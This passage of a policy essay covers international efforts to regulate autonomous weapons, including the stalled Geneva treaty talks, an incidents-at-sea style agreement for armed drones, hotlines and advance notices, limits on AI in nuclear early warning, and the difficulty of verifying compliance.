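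The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. After an all-night session, its conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without specifying whether it would be legally binding, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

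Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so it opposed the majority's aim even if Russia's objection was decisive.

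| Measure | Who accepted it | Does it bind? | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | No | A machine launching nuclear weapons to save time |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | 118 states, without the US or Russia | No | Machine control and errors in nuclear command |
| US defence act, 2024 | United States | It is law, but only states a policy | A nuclear launch without human action |
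| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, including the US | No | Automation bias and systems that malfunction |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US | No | Automation bias and loss of nuclear control |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | United States | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can change it | Autonomous attacks that spread beyond the commander's intentions |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | No known legal duty | Misreading an accident as an attack |
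| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China, by Bessent's account | No known legal duty | Major operations begun by a machine |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | The convention's 128 parties | It commits them only to talks | Possibly flash war, depending on the text |

None of these measures directly addresses systems that learn to favour force. A commander who approved a strike recommended by such a system would have met every requirement for human control. The testing promised in the Political Declaration could expose the fault, but only if testers included the enemy's retaliation in their scenarios.

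### An incidents agreement for drones

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the usual model for rules on autonomous systems. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement requires captains to stay well clear of the other navy's ships and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at those ships. The navies also agreed on signals, exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. The agreement is binding, but it does not limit how many ships either side can have or require inspections.

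In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. The 1972 agreement relies on captains who can read a signal, recognise a bluff and fear for their own crews. An uncrewed boat responds suitably only if engineers have programmed it to, so a new agreement would have to turn good seamanship into instructions that software can follow.

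Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Before the patrol, each navy tells the other where its boats will operate and for how long. The boats broadcast a radio signal that identifies them as uncrewed. Both navies have agreed that a collision does not count as an attack, and that no boat may fire automatically in response to one.

Two boats now approach head-on at 30 knots each, closing one nautical mile a minute. The agreement requires them to begin turning right when they are a mile apart, which leaves a minute for the manoeuvre and for an operator ashore to notice a problem. If they waited until they were 500 metres apart, they would have only 16 seconds. One boat's steering fails, and it turns left and collides with the other boat, which sinks.

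The remaining boats hold their fire and keep their distance. The duty officer responsible for the faulty boat sends an agreed code meaning "unintended collision, withdrawing" and orders the rest of the patrol to move away. Both navies save their sensor recordings. Within three days, they exchange the boats' tracks and agree on who may recover the wreck. At the next annual meeting, they might decide that boats should start turning at two miles.

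The withdrawal is more convincing than the message, because an attacker could also claim to have had an accident. Imagine 100 such collisions, 70 accidental and 30 deliberate. If the other navy apologises every time, an apology leaves the chance that a collision was accidental at 70%. But an attacker would usually want to keep its boats in place, so suppose the navy withdraws them after 63 of the accidents and only 3 of the deliberate collisions. A withdrawal then raises the chance that the collision was accidental to 95%.

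Governments can manage such incidents without a special agreement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke by telephone the next day, and neither side retaliated with force. An agreement would help most if drones could shoot back before officials had spoken.

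It would also need to settle the legal status of drones. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. A navy is unlikely to seize a crewed warship so casually. Rules would also not prevent every deliberate collision. Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, while the 1972 agreement was in force, because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

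### Hotlines, notices and shared tests

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to resolve. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or if an accident created a risk of nuclear war. A similar arrangement could cover AI failures. A duty officer who discovered that a warning came from faulty software would send an authenticated message identifying the affected system, what it had done and which forces had stopped. The other side would confirm receipt and check the message against its own sensor data.

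A hotline helps only if somebody with authority answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. AI could make such a delay more dangerous if automated forces kept reacting during it. A hotline also can't stop a fight between two swarms that lasts less than a minute, though it could help governments keep the fight from spreading.

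Advance notice gives the other side an innocent explanation before anything happens. A navy might announce when and where it will operate drones, roughly how many, whether they can fire without approval, and whom to call. This could reduce the uncertainty about a rival's AI that led players in the CSIS crisis games to choose heavier attacks. But revealing the location of a secret patrol would help an enemy find it, so states would probably announce exercises and routine patrols and keep their most sensitive missions secret.

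Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. Norway told other governments, including Russia's, that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the information did not reach Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. An agreement on drones would therefore have to get notices both to the people watching the screens and into the software that classifies what they see.

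States could also share standards for testing. They might first agree on a list of dangerous situations to test, such as a lost radio link, a false missile track or a collision with an unarmed vessel. Each state would test its own systems and report which tests it had run, perhaps with a summary of the results. Engineers could then exchange lessons from accidents without handing over their code. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the new dialogue would include sharing testing methods. That is a modest start, since governments are much less willing to share the results, from which an enemy would learn where a weapon fails.

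### The AI that shapes the warning

Most promises about nuclear weapons concern the decision to launch, but AI could influence that decision much earlier, from the first detection of a missile to the list of options a president sees. A president who ordered a launch based only on the output of that software would still have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made.

Negotiators could deal with this by setting separate rules for each function of nuclear command. They might ban AI from giving or authenticating a launch order, and from releasing a weapon when communications fail. They could allow AI in warning systems to help detect a launch, but require confirmation from a separate sensor whose data that AI had not processed. The United States already looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects.

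This separation matters more than the number of people involved in the decision. If one AI program misread the data from both sensors in the same way, the second sensor would prevent none of the 90 needless wars in the earlier example, even if a president approved every launch.

A complete ban on AI in warning systems would give up possible benefits, such as catching a faulty sensor or giving a leader more time. It would also be hard to define, because these systems have used automated data processing for decades. A rule that protects an independent check seems more useful than a complete ban.

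### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person controls, because only the software differs. The drone's owner will not want to show that software to a rival, who could search it for weaknesses.

Random inspections would not solve this. If 25 of a navy's 500 drones run forbidden software, inspectors who examine 20 at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to zero if the navy replaces the software by radio before the inspectors arrive. Watching how fast a drone reacts would not help much either, because a programmer could add a delay to imitate a human operator.

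Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each weapon would keep a secure record of the human commands behind an attack, and its owner would deposit a digital fingerprint of that record. After a suspicious incident, investigators could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This could show that a person had pressed a button, but not that the person had understood the situation or that the owner had recorded every attack honestly.

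Some rules are easier to verify than others. A navy can see whether a rival's drones come too close or point weapons at its ships, and can usually tell whether an announced patrol stays in its area. It can't easily see whether a rival officer checked an AI's recommendation before approving it. An incidents agreement is therefore easier to enforce than a general promise of human control, even though the promise covers more.

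### Should the rules be binding?

Governments that resist a treaty have serious arguments. American and Russian officials have long said that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. States also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and a careless definition could ban automatic defences that protect a ship's crew. The US government has argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. A state that obeys a ban may also be at a disadvantage against one that cheats, and verification is too weak to remove that risk.

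Some restrictions could make a crisis less stable. If a treaty forced a navy to switch off its automatic missile defences, waiting for an attack would be riskier for its ships, so the navy would have more reason to strike first. This is a good argument for exempting such defences from a treaty, but it doesn't justify leaving armed swarms without limits.

Supporters of a treaty reply that voluntary promises are weakest when states most need them. The drop from about 60 endorsements in Seoul to 35 signatures in A Coruña is consistent with that. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, but the Geneva mandate delays even the draft text until 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that a diplomat complained military powers had imposed many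 obstacles.

The claim that existing law is enough is also less persuasive for escalation than for protecting civilians. Lawyers usually assess attacks one at a time, asking whether each has a military target and avoids excessive civilian harm. If two drone fleets at sea automatically exchanged fire within seconds, every shot might pass that test, and the exchange could still start a war that neither government wanted. The Red Cross has proposed limits on how long and where an autonomous weapon can operate, and on what it can target. Those limits are meant mainly to protect people, but they would also restrict how far an automated exchange could spread.

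States have much less reason to fear falling behind when a rule doesn't limit their military strength. A navy that agrees never to let its swarms fire automatically could lose badly if its rival cheats. It gives up little by agreeing to announce patrols and stay a mile away from the rival's ships, and it would soon notice cheating. This helped the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement succeed as much as its legal force did, since captains on both sides wanted fewer collisions.

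States that want a stronger treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could discourage companies and smaller armed forces from developing the worst weapons. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. If they stayed out of this one too, it would not bind the forces most likely to face one another with large numbers of autonomous weapons.
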